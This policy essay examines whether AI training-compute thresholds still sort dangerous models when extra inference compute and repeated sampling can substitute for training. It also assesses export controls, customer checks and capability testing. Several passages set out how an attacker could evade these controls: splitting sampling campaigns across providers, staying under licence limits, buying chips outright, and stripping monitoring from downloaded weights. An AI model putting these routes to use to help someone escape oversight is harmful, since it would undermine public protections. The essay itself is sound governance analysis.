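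Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared newer models by training compute and by the number of tokens they wrote. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while the best models with ten times as much training compute needed 111,300.

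Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10^1.4, or about 25, times as many tokens to do as well. But the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, so the ratio seems to be lower on this test. Counting tokens also overstates how much computing the weaker models use, because models with less training usually have fewer parameters. If a model with a tenth of the training compute has a third of the parameters, generating 14 times as many tokens takes less than five times as much computing.

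Extra compute for running a model may replace even more training compute when the training is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses Ord's reading of two charts of performance on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute to run the model raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The article treats this comparison cautiously because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis.

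### When a training threshold still sorts models

Let s be the number of tenfold increases in running compute that make up for one tenfold cut in training compute. A model trained with 1/G as much compute as another then needs G^s times as much running compute to match it. In Villalobos and Atkinson's range, s is between 1 and 2.

Someone who can use X times the usual compute to run a model therefore needs X^(1/s) times less training compute. Suppose models become dangerous in ordinary use at 10^26 FLOP of training. The table shows how much training makes a model equally dangerous when an attacker uses more compute to run it.

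| Exchange rate s | 100 times the usual running compute | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 1.4 | 4 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |

When s is 4, the EU threshold still covers every dangerous model in the table. When s is 2, it misses some if an attacker can spend 1,000 times the usual amount, and when s is 1.4, it misses some if the attacker can spend 100 times the usual amount. A threshold of 10^26 misses some dangerous models in every row.

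A company with millions of users couldn't afford to run every request a thousand times, but an attacker with one important task might be able to. If one attempt costs one cent, a thousand cost $10. Ord expects the threat to appear first in this form, with someone spending many times the usual amount on a few tasks.

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much running compute. Ruiloba Portilla considers this less likely, although Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate of 1.4 gives a similar factor, 16,000, for the same gap. They disagree mainly about whether running compute can substitute for training compute across so large a gap. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, performance levelled off in every period, although newer models could usually use more tokens before it did.

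That analysis didn't cover repeated sampling, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Its tokens come from longer reasoning in single runs, where gains can level off for other reasons. *Large Language Monkeys* showed that the point where repeated attempts stop helping may depend as much on the verifier as on the model.

For repeated attempts, s also varies with task length. Under the half-life model, suppose one AI model has a half-life of eight hours, and another with a tenth of the training compute has a half-life of two hours. Compared with the stronger model, the weaker one needs 1.7 times as many attempts on a two-hour task, 8 times as many on an eight-hour task and 4,096 times as many on a 32-hour task. If each attempt uses the same compute, s is 0.2, 0.9 and 3.6 respectively.

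So the same threshold could sort models well for long network attacks and badly for short searches through code. This would fit AISI's tests, in which open-weight models kept up better on short hacking tasks than on a simulated network. Ruiloba Portilla found a related pattern in two gpt-oss models, the larger of which had about nine times as much training. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token of reasoning improved the larger model's score five times as much as the smaller one's. On an easier test of agents using tools, the smaller model gained more per token.

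The available data aren't enough to determine s for dangerous tasks. Ruiloba Portilla had few test results for each combination of training and running compute, and relied on estimates of training compute for most closed models. The tests were mostly in science and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. For tasks without a good check, the trade is probably worse for the weak model.

### Whether the thresholds are worth keeping

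Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter that is easy to apply. Training compute correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can check it. Most developers fall far below the threshold and have nothing extra to do. Heim and Koessler don't treat training compute as a measure of risk, and they want closer study of a model to decide what safeguards it needs.

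On this view, it does little harm if a safe model crosses the compute threshold, because further tests can clear it. Repeated sampling makes it more serious that a dangerous model may be missed. If a model is dangerous only when given a thousand attempts, it may stay below the threshold and never trigger those tests.

Defenders can reply that extra attempts help large models too. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training scored higher at any given token budget, and Ord expects the most capable systems to remain those with a lot of training compute. A regulator who studies the largest models should therefore see most of the dangerous abilities there first. This is a good reason to keep the filter, but it only gives regulators advance notice. In hacking, AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, and waiting for the next legislative session could easily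 take that long.

Sara Hooker argued in the same year that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Better data, distillation from stronger models and more computing during use can all make a small model more capable. The falling cost of running models supports her claim that the link changes quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, though other ways of averaging give factors from 27 to 32,000. Part of the fall comes from smaller models that can do what only larger ones used to do.

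Regulators could answer Hooker by lowering the threshold as methods improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which ran the fellowship that supported Ruiloba Portilla's work, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Epoch estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it, while the EU's presumption doesn't. But a lower threshold also covers many more harmless models, and regulators can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

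Ord has moved towards the defenders of training-compute thresholds. In February 2025, Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warned that more computing during use could derail this approach. The October report says only that it complicates the approach and is no reason to abandon thresholds. Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to make good use of extra computing. The lower threshold would cover reasoning models such as gpt-oss-120b but not older models without that training, even though they can gain a great deal from repeated attempts.

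*Beyond Training* (2026) finds agreement in the recent literature that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but can't be the only form of regulation. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) goes further and argues that regulating individual models is no longer enough, because so much of an AI agent's ability comes from its tools and the computing power it uses. Its example is a hacking agent that scans many databases and tests many exploits.

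The training compute threshold seems worth keeping because it is good at finding the few new models that might be the first to do something dangerous. But it would be a mistake to treat a model below the threshold as safe.

### Limits on the chips that run models

Governments could instead restrict the computing that people use to run models. The United States took a step in this direction on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires overseas data centres to get a licence if they rent out a significant volume of computing on advanced chips to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, so this rule, unlike the training thresholds, applies to use.

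The limit is far too high to affect a small sampling campaign. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the size in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could generate more than 600 billion tokens a day with gpt-oss-120b, so a customer could run a billion-token campaign every few minutes without the data centre needing a licence.

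The rule adds up the chips in data centres that work together as one system, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a large training run between sites. Repeated sampling is much easier to split, because the attempts don't need to communicate. Someone could make a hundred attempts with each of ten unconnected providers and get the same result as from a thousand attempts in one place.

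The new rule might also encourage people to buy chips instead of renting them. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that the seller GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales of Nvidia's B300 chips to the rule. This is weak evidence, because sellers have an interest in describing demand as strong. But if GPU Mart is right, some computing has moved from data centres that must check their customers to machines that only their owners can monitor.

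Export controls can still hinder an attacker who needs millions of long attempts, which take many chips for a long time, but they would do little to stop someone who needs only a thousand short ones. The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government had never enforced, including its separate export category for model weights.

### Checks on customers

Know-your-customer rules require a provider to find out who is using its machines. The November rule, for example, requires data centres to look into who owns or controls their customers. An earlier US rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, similarly requires companies that receive certain chip exports to China to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

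These checks could stop a known criminal group or a company under sanctions from renting chips under its own name. They're less useful against an unknown attacker with a credit card, because a 28-hour rental of one H100 looks like thousands of others. To recognise the attack, the provider would have to examine what the customer's software is doing, and most customers would object to that. There is no provider to check what runs on a privately owned machine.

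Researchers have also proposed controls on the running model. *Beyond Training* mentions ways to verify what a model has computed, limits on what an agent may do, and monitoring of a model's written reasoning. A company that serves a model to the public could apply these, but an attacker with a downloaded copy could leave them out. Controls inside the chip would be harder to remove, although counting operations alone would not distinguish hacking from office work.

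### Testing the model instead of counting operations

A law could use capability thresholds like those that developers set for themselves. Ord suggests that regulators test what models can do with a large computing budget. The EU could do this under existing law, since the Commission can already designate a model based on its capabilities. California would have to change SB 53, which defines a frontier model partly by its training compute. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models also tells developers to account for the computing power models use when they run, but this helps only with models that the law already covers.

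Capability thresholds would at least be based on what matters, because a tester can give a small model a thousand attempts and see what it achieves. But testing every model this way would be expensive. A regulator could still use a training compute threshold to decide which models get a full test, provided it also tested a sample of models below the threshold. The sample would show how much the trade-off between training compute and the compute used to run a model has shifted, and whether the threshold needs to be lowered.

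In 2026, the US government also tested some frontier models before release. These tests can lead to better safeguards or a delayed release. But they focus on the newest and strongest models, so they would not affect an attacker who makes many attempts with an older open-weight model.

None of these tests can detect runs on a private machine. They help only if someone acts on the results before the weights are public, while the developer can still withhold them. The weights of gpt-oss-120b became public in August 2025, so regulators now have to rely on whoever defends the targets.
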